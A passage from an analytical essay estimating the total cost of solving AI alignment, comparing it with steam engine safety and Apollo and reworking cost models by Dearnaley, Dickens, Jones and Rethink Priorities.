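| 3,600 | About 1870. Engineers had safety valves and the main laws of thermodynamics, but 75–88% of the work remained. | About 1945. Germany had fired V-2 rockets at London. |
| 10,000 | 1880–1890. The work was close to done. | About 1950. American teams had test-fired most of the captured V-2s and were designing an improved version. |
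| 27,000 | 1895 or later. The work was almost or entirely done. | About 1954. An American test missile had flown 200 miles, and a Moon landing seemed decades or generations away. |

He judges that alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was after a comparable amount of work, and probably more advanced than rocketry was. He therefore thinks alignment will probably take more work than steam engine safety did and less than Apollo did, unless it needs a new way of thinking.

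The evidence that alignment is further along now than rocketry was in 1954 is weak. Dearnaley points out that the stock market is betting heavily that developers can build and control human-level AI, while nobody made a comparable bet on Moon rockets then. But investors may be confident that companies will build such systems and not have thought much about control, so their bets are weak evidence of how much alignment research remains.

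He also gives a direct estimate of progress, "about 10%, maybe 20% if you discount grunt-work". He bases this on a long review of developments since 2022, in which he argues that several older worries don't apply to language models and that researchers have made real advances on others. He says the percentages are a gut feeling, though he is fairly sure the field isn't 40% done. He doesn't calculate a total, but dividing the work so far by the fraction done gives one.

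| Work so far (person-years) | Total if 20% done | Total if 10% done |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 27,000 | 135,000 | 270,000 |

The central count implies 50,000–100,000 person-years, and the full range runs from 18,000 to 270,000. The columns measure different things because the 20% figure excludes the slow, detailed work. If both percentages are right and all the work so far has been conceptual, alignment would need 50,000 person-years of conceptual work and another 50,000 of detailed work. Detailed work would then be a smaller share of the total than it was in steam engine safety, where inspection alone took most of the effort.

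The historical comparisons point to a higher total. The midpoint on a log scale between 30,000 person-years for steam engine safety and 3.5 million for Apollo is about 324,000. If alignment took that much work, the field would be 3% done. Dearnaley's answer to Olah's question and his estimate of progress are compatible, but an analyst would get quite different medians from them.

Dividing the effort so far by the fraction done gives the total effort only if that fraction is the share of the work done. People may instead judge how much they understand. By 1960, rocketry had used about 100,000 person-years, some 3% of the total through Apollo. An engineer that year might reasonably have said that people understood 30% of what a Moon landing required. Dividing 100,000 by 30% would have given about 333,000 person-years, a tenth of the true figure. Dearnaley expects alignment to have a similar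 late stage, when people basically know what to do but still have to reduce the chance of failure repeatedly.

Other researchers would choose very different fractions for how much of the work is done. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, some now think the field has done most of it. If 10,000 person-years of work is 60% of the total, the total is about 17,000. Hubinger's view that the hard problems have yet to appear could justify a fraction of 1%, which implies a total of a million. Cotton-Barratt's warning about extrapolating from partial progress applies to all these fractions.

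An analyst could turn these ranges into a distribution by treating them as independent 90% ranges on a log scale. If past work is 3,600–27,000 person-years and the fraction of the total completed is 10–20%, the total has a lognormal distribution with a median of about 70,000 person-years and a 90% range of 24,000 to 202,000. Widening the fraction to 1–40% raises the median to about 156,000 and widens the 90% range to 19,000 to 1.3 million. A better way to measure progress would therefore narrow the distribution much more than better records of past work.

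The fraction of the work already done also determines how long the rest will take if the field keeps growing at the same rate. Dearnaley calculates that at 20% annual growth, total work will reach about two and a half times its present level in five years, so a field that is 10% done now would be 25% done then. It would finish after about 13 years, whether the work so far amounts to 3,600 person-years or 27,000. With 50% annual growth from now on, it would be about 40% done after five years and finish after a little more than seven. If alignment takes as much work as Apollo and 10,000 person-years have been done so far, finishing would take about 32 years at 20% growth and 16 at 50%. These calculations leave out work by AI systems, which could supply far more labour.

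### Conversion to dollars

The next table uses three assumed costs per person-year. The lowest, $200,000, covers a modest salary and overheads with little computing. The middle, $500,000, covers a well-paid researcher with some computing. The highest, $1 million, adds another $500,000 for large experiments.

| Basis | Person-years | At $200,000 | At $500,000 | At $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
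| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | $3–6 billion | $7.5–15 billion | $15–30 billion |
| P vs NP | 6,000–60,000 | $1.2–12 billion | $3–30 billion | $6–60 billion |
| Alignment, central count | 50,000–100,000 | $10–20 billion | $25–50 billion | $50–100 billion |
| Alignment, full range | 18,000–270,000 | $3.6–54 billion | $9–135 billion | $18–270 billion |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | $660–740 billion | $1.7–1.9 trillion | $3.3–3.7 trillion |

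All the alignment figures fall between $1 billion and $1 trillion, the endpoints of the earlier log-uniform example. They include past work, which cost about $5 billion, using the central count of person-years at $500,000 each. Subtracting that leaves a remaining cost of $20–45 billion.

Apollo shows how much converting between dollars and person-years can distort a comparison. The programme cost about $200 billion in today's money, as Dearnaley notes. Dividing this by NASA's 3.2–3.6 million person-years gives only about $56,000–63,000 per person-year, including the cost of the rockets. The person-years also cover Mercury and Gemini, but those programmes were much smaller. Real wages were lower in the 1960s, and Apollo employed many production workers as well as researchers.

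"As hard as Apollo" could therefore mean $200 billion, if alignment costs as many dollars, or about $1.75 trillion, if it takes as many person-years at $500,000 each. These figures are almost an order of magnitude apart, so a probability assigned to an Apollo-sized problem is ambiguous unless the forecaster says which one they mean.

### Problems with the comparisons

Choosing which work to count strongly affects the result. Dearnaley counts only safety work for steam engines but all the work for rockets. He says that separating out steam safety makes the comparison with alignment fairer and spaces the labels more evenly on a log scale. Even spacing is a weak reason for a choice that sets the lower limit of the estimate. If, hypothetically, safety made up a tenth of the work on rockets, counting only that tenth would lower the upper limit from 3.5 million person-years to 350,000.

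The projects also met very different standards. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded, and three of the 33 Apollo astronauts died. Alignment would not count as solved if one superintelligent system in seven failed. Making Moon landings as reliable as modern air travel would have taken much more work, and the same may be true of the final stage of alignment. The date at which steam engines became "reasonably safe" is a matter of judgement. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first general boiler code only in 1915, so a stricter standard would have added at least 15 years of work.

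An analyst can add up the person-years only for finished projects, such as steam engines and Apollo. Fusion power still has no total after decades of work, and abandoned projects have none either. Comparing alignment only with successes therefore makes its likely total look too low, and the same bias affects an α estimated only from solved problems. Including P vs NP helps a little, but its total is a guess about the future, much like the estimate for alignment itself.

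One reader of Dearnaley's essay objected that a person-year achieves more today than in the nineteenth century because researchers have better tools, share their findings faster and can run alignment experiments cheaply. The reader added that a small number of people produce a disproportionate share of the important results, so supporting them could save a great deal of work. Dearnaley replied that his 10% figure reflects progress made mostly in the last five years, when researchers already had these advantages.

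This is a good answer for the total obtained by dividing the work so far by the fraction done, because both figures refer to modern research, but it doesn't fix the comparison with past projects. Suppose one modern person-year is worth three older ones. Steam engine safety would then have taken 5,000–10,000 modern person-years, and rocketry about 1.2 million. Alignment has already taken about 10,000 and is clearly unfinished, so it would look harder than steam engine safety, while the Apollo-sized case would take a third as many person-years as in the table.

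Dearnaley expects alignment to resemble nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography, where a single hard discovery can matter most. His reason is that safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions and fixing one weakness after another. He thinks people who group alignment with P vs NP probably believe that most current work won't help with superintelligence, and that success needs an abstract advance that few or no people are working on. He doubts this, but he can't rule out that alignment lacks a piece of theory comparable to aerodynamics in aviation safety.

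If the pessimists are right, the count of 10,000 person-years is misleading. Suppose only 500 of those person-years went into relevant ideas, and those ideas are 10% of the way to a solution. Alignment then needs 5,000 person-years of the right work in total. If the field keeps devoting only 5% of its effort to that work, it will use 100,000 person-years overall. Moving people to better ideas could help more than doubling the budget, provided someone can recognise those ideas and enough people are able to work on them.

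### Large budgets and cost overruns

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $21–23 billion in 2018 dollars. Research and development accounted for about 3.7% of this, or $786 million. Most of the money went into plants for producing uranium and plutonium. The accounts list the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, separately at a similar cost, so counting it as research roughly doubles the research share.

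Research might make up an equally small share of spending on alignment. If research cost $50 billion and that were 3.7% of the total, the whole effort would cost about $1.35 trillion. The comparison is loose, because developers can copy software for almost nothing once they have a method that works, while each bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium. The comparison fits better if every new system needs expensive testing and monitoring.

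Projects also tend to cost more than planners expect. In a 2023 book, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the costs of large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that information-technology projects exceeded their budgets by 73% on average. The overruns had a long tail. 18% of the projects overran by at least half, and those cost about five and a half times their budgets on average. In aerospace, 42% of projects overran by at least half, but their average overrun was smaller, at 119%.

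If an analyst budgets $50 billion for alignment and expects it to overrun its budget as information-technology projects do on average, the mean cost is about $87 billion. If the long tail follows a Pareto distribution, these figures imply an α of about 1.4, a 1.3% chance that the cost exceeds $500 billion, and a 0.2% chance that it reaches the $1.75 trillion of an Apollo-sized problem.

Those chances are probably too low for alignment. Planners usually set a budget after they have a design, and they have often seen similar projects finished. Alignment has no agreed design, and its "budget" comes from a guess about how much of the work is done. A forecast should add ordinary overruns to that uncertainty rather than replace it with them. An estimate based on Apollo's actual cost already includes Apollo's overruns, so it shouldn't be adjusted for them again.

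The probability of very high costs therefore depends mainly on how likely the analyst thinks alignment is to be a much larger problem than it now appears. For example, an analyst might give a 75% chance to the narrower lognormal distribution, with its median of 70,000 person-years, a 15% chance to an Apollo-sized total of 3.5 million, and a 10% chance to alignment never being solved. At $500,000 per person-year, $100 billion would then have a 71% chance of being enough. Raising the budget to $1 trillion would add less than four percentage points, while $1.75 trillion would bring the chance to 90%. If alignment is solvable, the mean cost is about $330 billion, and the Apollo-sized case accounts for nearly nine tenths of it.

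## A distribution from $1 billion to $1 trillion

Converting Dearnaley's person-years to dollars requires an assumption about what a researcher costs. Michael Dickens (2026) estimates the cost directly in dollars in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*. He puts the total cost of alignment between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with 75% of the probability above $32 billion, the midpoint of the range on a log scale. This is probably the most explicit published distribution over the dollar cost, although he built the model to answer a question about animals.

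### What the model compares

Dickens uses "alignment" to mean getting a superintelligent system to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. "Alignment-to-animals" is the further task of making that goal good for animals. Work on it makes a difference only if people solve alignment and the aligned system would not have treated animals well anyway. He wanted to know whether an extra dollar is better spent on alignment or on alignment-to-animals.

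| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that people solve alignment | 12% |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| How many times cheaper alignment-to-animals is | 3 to 30 (90% range) |
| Field-building multiplier, for the later spending that a dollar on alignment-to-animals attracts | 1 to 10 |
| Harm to animals in the bad outcome, relative to the benefit in the good one | 0.01 to 0.1 (90% range) |

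The model values a dollar at one divided by the cost of the problem it goes to. If alignment costs D and alignment-to-animals is r times cheaper, a dollar is worth 1/D on the former and r/D on the latter. Let m be the field-building multiplier, P the chance that people solve alignment and q the chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default. The value of alignment-to-animals relative to alignment is then

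(r/D × m × P × (1 − q)) / (1/D) = r × m × P × (1 − q).

D cancels, so the cost of alignment doesn't affect the output, as Dickens writes. This formula is a reconstruction from his description, but it fits his results. If r and m are lognormal, their means are about 12.1 and 4.0, and the formula gives 1.8. Dickens reports 1.7, from a random simulation whose results vary slightly between runs. Counting only benefits to animals, he finds alignment-to-animals 2.7 times as valuable, and the formula also gives 2.7.

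The agreement is useful because a language model wrote the first draft of the code. Dickens gave an outline to Squiggle AI, which generates models of this kind, then corrected the result and chose every input himself. In *Introducing Squiggle AI*, Ozzie acknowledges that the tool's developers have no quantitative measure of how good its models are.

D cancels, but the 12% chance of solving alignment doesn't, and it comes from the distribution over D. Raising it to 20% would raise the main result from 1.7 to about 2.9. It could also change which option is better for animals. Dickens notes that without any field-building effect, alignment research is 1.5 times as good for animals as alignment-to-animals. At 20%, alignment-to-animals would instead be about 10% better.

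### Reconstructing the distribution

Dickens calculates the 12% as the probability that total investment in alignment exceeds its cost, which is F(z) in the threshold model. His post gives the range and the 75% weight, but the shape of the curve and the amount invested are only in the model's code. The simplest assumption about the shape is that the distribution is log-uniform within each half of the range. All the figures below rest on that assumption and are not Dickens's own.

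For a budget z of up to $31.6 billion, the chance of success is

P(D ≤ z) = 0.25 × ln(z / $1 billion) / ln(31.6),

and for a larger budget, up to $1 trillion, it is

P(D ≤ z) = 0.25 + 0.75 × ln(z / $31.6 billion) / ln(31.6).

Each tenfold increase in spending raises the probability of solving alignment by 17 percentage points in the lower half of the range (on a log scale) and by 50 in the upper half. The median cost is $100 billion and the mean is about $212 billion. A log-uniform prior over the same range has a median of $32 billion and a mean of $145 billion, so the extra weight on high costs triples the median and raises the mean by about half.

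Setting the first formula equal to 12% gives a total investment of about $5.2 billion. Dickens may have used a range of investments instead of a single figure. If that range is symmetrical on a log scale and lies between $1 billion and $32 billion, $5.2 billion is its midpoint.

This figure depends on the shape of the distribution. A density that rises in a straight line on the log scale, from zero at $1 billion to its highest point at $1 trillion, also puts exactly 75% of its probability above $32 billion. Its median is $132 billion, its mean is $248 billion, and a 12% chance of success takes about $11 billion. This shape is arguably more natural, because in the reconstruction an extra dollar suddenly becomes three times as valuable when spending passes $32 billion. The investment implied by the 12% is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two.

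A further difficulty is that the 12% includes the chance that existing work was already enough, which is known to be false. If the field has already spent $2 billion without success, the chance of solving alignment by the time total spending reaches $5.2 billion falls from 12% to 7%. At $500,000 per person-year, Dearnaley's central count implies past spending of about $5 billion, which would reduce the chance to less than 1%. After $5 billion without success, total spending would have to reach about $22 billion for the chance to be 12%.

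### Sensitivity to the inputs

The table changes one input at a time. When an endpoint changes, 75% of the probability still lies above the new midpoint on the log scale.

| Change | Chance of success | Median cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | $100 billion | $212 billion |
| 90% of the probability in the upper half | 5% | $147 billion | $253 billion |
| 50% in the upper half | 24% | $32 billion | $145 billion |
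| 25% in the upper half | 36% | $10 billion | $77 billion |
| Range starts at $100 million | 21% | $46 billion | $162 billion |
| Range ends at $100 billion | 18% | $22 billion | $30 billion |
| Range ends at $10 trillion | 9% | $464 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Total investment of $2 billion | 5% | $100 billion | $212 billion |
| Total investment of $20 billion | 22% | $100 billion | $212 billion |
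| Total investment of $100 billion | 50% | $100 billion | $212 billion |

Since $5.2 billion lies in the lower half of the range, the chance of success is proportional to the weight on that half. Raising that weight from 25% to 50% doubles the chance. As with the plain log-uniform prior, the ceiling affects the mean far more than the chance of success.

The investment figure matters as much as any assumption about cost. Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, separates futures in which superintelligence is a long way off from those in which it arrives soon. Investment would probably differ greatly between them. Suppose the field has a one-third chance of a long wait, during which it invests $50 billion, and a two-thirds chance of a short one, during which it invests $2 billion. The overall chance of success is then 15%. Using the average investment of $18 billion would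 give 21%, because investing more than the average in the long case helps less than investing below it in the short case hurts.

Giving "never" a probability of 20% lowers the chance of success from 12% to just under 10% and raises the median to about $178 billion.

### Proportional credit and tipping probability

A funder wants to know how likely an extra dollar is to turn failure into success. Dickens agrees that this matters most, but he found that modeling it directly "made the math weird", so his model gives every dollar equal credit. If alignment costs $50 billion, each $1 billion counts as 2% of a solution.

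The tipping probability is easy to compute from the reconstruction. An extra dollar changes the result only if D lies just above the total that people would have invested anyway. At $5.2 billion, the chance per extra $1 billion is

0.25 / (5.2 × ln(31.6)) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

(A whole extra billion adds slightly less, 1.3 points, because the rate falls as spending grows.)

Proportional credit, the average of 1/D over the reconstructed distribution, is about 7.7% of a solution per $1 billion, more than five times the tipping probability. At that rate, the field's $5.2 billion would count as 40% of a solution, although the field has only a 12% chance of finding one.

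Some of the excess comes from cases where alignment is cheap. If it costs $1 billion, the formula still counts a benefit from the $4.2 billion that people spend after solving it. The rest comes from cases where alignment is expensive. If it costs $100 billion, the formula includes 5% of the value of a solution for the $5.2 billion spent, although nobody completes the solution. In the threshold model, neither the extra spending nor the unfinished work has any benefit. Unfinished work could still be valuable if partial progress makes AI safer, but then the threshold model is the wrong one.

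A milder version would divide the actual chance of success equally among the dollars invested. The table compares that equal share with the tipping probability.

| Total investment | Chance of success | Equal share per $1 billion, in percentage points | Tipping probability per extra $1 billion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 5% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| $5.2 billion | 12% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
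| $20 billion | 22% | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| $100 billion | 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| $500 billion | 85% | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The average value per dollar spent equals the value of the next dollar at about $2.7 billion. Above that, the average is higher, so a funder who relied on it would overestimate the value of giving more. At $500 billion, the overestimate is about fourfold.

Dickens's own credit of 1/D would be 7.7% in every row, because it depends on the cost and not on how much other people invest. This weakens the argument he set out to test. In September 2025 he argued that an extra dollar should go further in AI-for-animals work than in AI safety, because AI-for-animals work receives much less than 20% as much funding. In the model, this funding gap matters only through the field-building multiplier.

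He doesn't explain what made the mathematics weird, but the lack of past spending on alignment-to-animals would be enough to cause problems. If that problem costs a tenth as much as alignment, it costs at least $100 million, so a donor who gives the first $1 million has no chance of changing the outcome. A Pareto distribution has the opposite problem, because its chance of success per dollar, α/z, grows without limit as past spending approaches zero. Proportional credit avoids both problems because it gives every dollar, including the first, a share of the credit.

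It also makes D cancel, but only if the analyst takes the ratio before averaging over possible costs. An investment of $5.2 billion is enough only when alignment is cheap, and alignment-to-animals would then be cheap too. So work on animals matters in exactly the cases where each dollar achieves the most. Averaging the credit for each kind of work over the reconstructed distribution and then dividing gives a ratio of about 11 instead of 1.7. Dickens considered 1.7 a close call between the two problems, but a ratio that depends so heavily on the order of two calculations probably can't support that conclusion.

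### Checking the prior against its chance of success

Dickens offers no data for the cost range, but he does check one of its consequences against his intuition. The 12% chance of success roughly matched, though he would have guessed somewhat higher, perhaps 20%. He left the inputs alone because he didn't want to adjust them to fit his expectations.

Checking the chance of success that a prior implies is a sensible way to test it. Few people have an intuition about whether solving alignment would cost $30 billion or $300 billion, but many have an opinion about whether the effort will succeed. If a distribution implied a 90% chance of success, a pessimist would know that something was wrong with it.

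A single match can't confirm the distribution, however, because the chance of success depends on both the cost and the investment. In the reconstruction, all of these combinations give 12%:

- 50% of the probability in the upper half and $2.3 billion of investment
- 75% in the upper half and $5.2 billion
- 90% in the upper half and $34 billion

The gap between 12% and 20% is also larger than it looks. To reach 20% by changing only one input, Dickens would have to reduce the weight on the upper half from 75% to 58% or triple the investment to about $16 billion.

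Checking several budgets would reveal more. The reconstruction gives a 50% chance of success for $100 billion, 75% for $316 billion and 100% for $1 trillion. Someone who doubts that today's methods can work at all would probably reject the 100% figure, and would have to raise the upper limit or assign some probability to alignment never being solved.

His other writing from the same month provides further checks. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, divides the future into five cases:

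| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Alignment is "not that hard", and current techniques or extensions of them work | 15% |
| Advanced AI takes a long time to arrive | 15% |
| People collectively decide not to build superintelligence | 15% |
| Nothing dramatic happens, perhaps because his whole way of thinking is wrong | 15% |
| Misaligned AI kills everyone | 40% |

The first row alone exceeds the 12% in the cost model, which he had published a day earlier. If people build superintelligence soon only in the first and last cases, they succeed 15 times out of 55, or 27% of the time. In a comment on another essay, Dickens guessed that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would have an 80% chance of causing human extinction (Dickens, 2026, *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*). That leaves at most 20% for success.

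In the reconstruction, investments of $5.2 billion, $16 billion and $35 billion correspond to success chances of 12%, 20% and 27%, which are close for informal guesses about the future. An intuition about success that is accurate to within ten or fifteen percentage points therefore still leaves the budget, or the cost, uncertain by most of an order of magnitude.

The five cases also show how the inputs depend on one another. Dickens thinks people could solve alignment "the hard way" if they have more time, as they do in the second and third cases. He gives such a solution an 80% chance of being good for animals, and current techniques a 50% chance. The average of these, weighted by 30% and 15%, is the 70% in his cost model. But this calculation counts every future with more time as a success, so it assumes that people solve alignment in 45% of all futures.

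If the overall chance of success is 20% and current techniques account for 15 points of it, the hard way accounts for only 5. The chance that aligned AI is good for animals then falls to about 58%, and alignment-to-animals becomes about 4.2 times as cost-effective as alignment research, up from 1.7. Dickens lists the assumption that inputs are independent among the model's limitations, and he gives this pair as his example because his doubts about current approaches influenced both figures.

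### Beliefs behind the weight on high costs

Dickens doesn't explain why he chose 75%, but his essays suggest that it comes mainly from his opinion of current research. He shares the view, common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that today's popular approaches have little promise. He writes that, to his non-expert eye, nearly all proposals avoid the hard parts of the problem. He thinks techniques that train a model to behave well are likely to work for a while and then fail in extreme situations. If he's right, most of the difficult work remains, and the field may have to abandon much of what it has done.

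Dickens (2025), in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, finds another reason in the companies' plans to have somewhat superhuman AI systems work out how to align much more capable ones. He takes these plans as an admission that the problem is too hard for the companies to solve themselves. The inference is weak, since a company might hand over the work because AI labour is cheaper or faster, even if its own researchers could eventually finish the job.

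Many of Dickens's other complaints don't concern the cost of a solution. He points out that AI capabilities receive more than 100 times as much investment as safety, and that the current effort is nothing like Apollo. This is a reason to expect low investment, which the model already represents separately. He also criticises companies for dropping safety commitments when these become hard to keep. Careless companies could fail to apply a solution that already exists, so their behaviour lowers the chance of a good outcome without raising D. An analyst who uses such worries to raise the cost distribution as well as to lower the investment figure counts them twice.

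He also compares alignment to cryptography, where researchers normally spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. If alignment methods need similar testing, a large budget won't help a developer who has only six months.

### The case for lower costs

A plain log-uniform prior puts 50% on each side of $32 billion. To raise the upper half to 75%, an analyst needs evidence that is three times as likely if alignment costs more than $32 billion as if it costs less. The lack of a solution so far provides some of this evidence. If the field has already spent $5 billion without solving alignment, the upper half rises to 65%. Moving from 65% to 75% then requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, so modest pessimism about current methods is enough.

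People who want more weight on low costs can argue that inexpensive methods have worked well, since language models trained on human ratings mostly do what users ask. Dearnaley estimates that the field is already 10–20% of the way to a solution. The narrower lognormal distribution built from his figures has a median of $35 billion at $500,000 per person-year, and it puts 44% of the probability below $32 billion, compared with 25% in Dickens's distribution.

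That estimate relies on Dearnaley's judgement of how much of the work is done. If the share done so far could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, the probability that the total cost is below $32 billion drops to 24%, almost exactly Dickens's figure. Dickens seems to have reached his figure without counting person-years, so the agreement is mildly reassuring. Both figures still depend on one person's judgement of how far the field has come.

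Dickens and the optimists disagree about whether the behaviour of today's systems is evidence of how superintelligent ones will behave. Dickens expects current techniques to look successful until they fail, so their success so far gives him almost no reason to lower his estimate. An optimist also expects them to succeed now, but doesn't expect them to fail later. Evidence that both predicted can't settle the disagreement, so new results would help only if they came from systems or situations in which Dickens expects the techniques to fail.

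His views may also fit a distribution with two peaks better than a smooth one. The remaining cost would be fairly low if something like the current techniques works, and high if the field needs a much deeper theory. If 15% of the probability lay below $5 billion and the other 85% above $100 billion, raising total investment from $5 billion to $100 billion would not increase the chance of success, whereas in the reconstruction it adds 38 percentage points.

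## Cost distributions implied by models of optimal spending

Dickens chose a distribution for the cost of alignment and worked out the chance of success from it. Economists tend to start with a formula for how much spending lowers the risk from AI. An analyst can turn such a formula back into a distribution over cost. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability δ₀ if alignment stays unsolved and can't happen once people have solved it. If the risk after spending x is δ(x), then

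δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − F(x)), so F(x) = 1 − δ(x)/δ₀.

The economist may have had a different model in mind, such as one in which each extra dollar makes AI slightly safer, but the arithmetic is the same. Anyone who accepts both the formula and the threshold model is committed to a particular distribution over D.

### Jones's exponential function

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of GDP the United States should devote to preventing an AI catastrophe. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction about ten years away. If N people each spend x, the risk is

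δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

The baseline risk δ₀ is 1%, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, which he sets at one half. To choose the effectiveness α, he asks what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it. His baseline for ξ is also one half, and he tries values from 0 to 0.99. He chooses these values without data on what safety spending achieves.

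Let t be total spending, measured in years of GDP. The implied chance of success is then

F(t) = φ × (1 − (1 − ξ)^t).

Half of the risk remains no matter how much people spend, so 1 − φ corresponds to the probability of "never" solving the problem. If the problem is solvable, its cost follows an exponential distribution with a median of one year's GDP. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at a little over $310 billion, which makes the median about $31 trillion, or 31 times the top of Dickens's range.

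The table shows the median for other values of ξ and the optimal share of GDP to spend each year for ten years, according to Jones's equation. The last row shows the result of his equation for the highest value in his range.

| ξ | Implied median cost, if solvable | Recommended share of GDP per year | Removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $96 trillion | 7.2% | 15% |
| 0.5 | $31 trillion | 15.8% | 67% |
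| 0.8 | $13 trillion | 12.5% | 87% |
| 0.99 | $4.7 trillion | 6.9% | 96% |

The cost of solving alignment can't be inferred from recommended spending alone, because recommended spending first rises and then falls as alignment gets cheaper. When alignment is very expensive, extra money achieves little, and when it is cheap, a smaller budget is enough. A recommendation of about 7% of GDP therefore fits a median cost of $4.7 trillion and one of $96 trillion equally well.

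Jones also models a broader risk than misalignment, which includes people using AI to design a deadly virus. Part of the spending in his model would therefore go on defences that no alignment researcher would count towards D.

### What Jones recommends

The case for spending rests on the value that US government agencies place on a life, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

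He ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, and the other uncertain inputs from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Counting the welfare of one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raised the average to 18.4%. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised it to 20.7%. He told Gilson that the right amount is much larger than current spending.

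At the baseline, however, his inputs don't seem to support the result. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, removes half of the 0.5 percentage points of risk that can be removed. At $10 million a life, that 0.25-point reduction is worth only $25,000 a person. The equation in the March 2025 version of the paper appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, optimal spending would be zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk.

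Jones's conclusion still holds after this correction if one accepts AI researchers' risk estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which he cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But his claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify large budgets now holds only if alignment costs less or its cost distribution has a different shape.

### Exponential and logarithmic returns

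An exponential distribution concentrates most of its probability around one scale. With Jones's baseline inputs, there is a 90% chance that the cost is between $2.3 trillion and $134 trillion. The most probable tenfold range contains 70% of the probability, whereas no tenfold range contains more than 30% under Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb. The chance that the cost exceeds ten times the median is only 0.1%.

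Jones's simulations imply a much wider distribution, because he draws ξ uniformly between 0 and 0.99. Averaged over those draws, the chance that a solvable problem costs more than t years of GDP is close to 1/(1 + t), which is Laplace's rule of succession with each year's GDP as one trial. The chance that the cost exceeds ten years of GDP is therefore about 9%, and the mean cost is infinite. But the recommended budgets don't reflect this tail, because Jones optimizes spending separately for each run, as if people knew ξ in advance.

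The next table compares both curves with a log-uniform prior, which produces logarithmic returns. All three have the same median.

| Total spending, relative to the median cost | Exponential | Exponential with ξ unknown | Log-uniform, from 1/100 of the median to 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.7% | 1% | 0% |
| 1/10 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% | 75% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

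Under the exponential curve, doubling spending nearly doubles the chance of success while spending is far below the median, because each extra dollar adds about the same small amount to it. Once spending is a few times the median, further spending adds almost nothing. Under the log-uniform prior, every doubling adds 7.5 percentage points.

Changing only the shape of the cost distribution can reverse Jones's advice. This example keeps his 1% risk and the $31 trillion median, and charges for all ten years of spending. Half of the risk is removable, and removing it is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP, or $19 trillion. Under the exponential curve, the first dollar returns about 42 cents, so the best budget is zero. If the cost is instead log-uniform between $310 billion and $3,100 trillion, the best budget is about $2 trillion, or 0.65% of GDP a year for ten years, which has a 20% chance of solving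 the problem if it is solvable. Spending is worthwhile in this case because the log-uniform distribution puts a quarter of the probability on costs below $3.1 trillion, while the exponential puts 7% there.

### A megaproject with a 3% chance

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives a much more pessimistic figure for a much smaller budget. In 2023 it released a tool for comparing charitable projects. Dickens helped to build it as a contractor. Users enter their own probabilities, and the tool simulates the results 150,000 times. One of its ready-made examples is an "AI Misalignment Megaproject" that costs more than $8 billion and has about a 3% chance of success.

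A reader thought that $8 billion ought to achieve more than that. The team replied that it was "somewhat bearish on the ability of money by itself to solve problems". It said the technical problem might be too hard to solve in the time available with any amount of money, or so easy that others would solve it without the project. Even if the difficulty fell between those extremes, someone would have to persuade developers and governments to adopt the solution. The team also said that a billionaire with no connections in AI might find it harder to attract experts than an insider or the federal government would. It accepted that a few billion dollars might be more likely to have some effect than the example assumed, but said that the effect might be less likely to be good.

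The 3% would be quite informative if read as a point on the cost curve. If the field has already spent $5 billion without success and the project adds $8 billion, the reconstruction of Dickens's distribution gives the extra money about an 8% chance of solving alignment. A log-uniform prior from $5 billion to $1 trillion gives 18%. To get down to 3%, someone using that prior would have to put five sixths of the probability on costs above $1 trillion or on alignment never being solved. An exponential distribution with a median remaining cost of about $180 billion gives 3% without that adjustment.

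But a project's chance of success corresponds only loosely to a point on that curve. The curve counts all spending, whoever pays, while the megaproject's chance of success counts only success that would not have happened without it. That chance can therefore be low because the problem is cheap to solve and other people are about to solve it. It also depends on adoption, which D leaves out.

"Success" here also means far less than solving alignment. In the default text that one reader quoted, a successful intervention lowers existential risk by between 0.001 and 0.05 and eventually becomes obsolete. The default settings also let the project backfire. It has a 2.7% chance of having any effect, and that effect has a 70% chance of being good, so the chance of helping is 1.9% and the chance of doing harm is 0.8%. A cumulative probability can't represent the harm, because cumulative probabilities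 never fall as spending grows.

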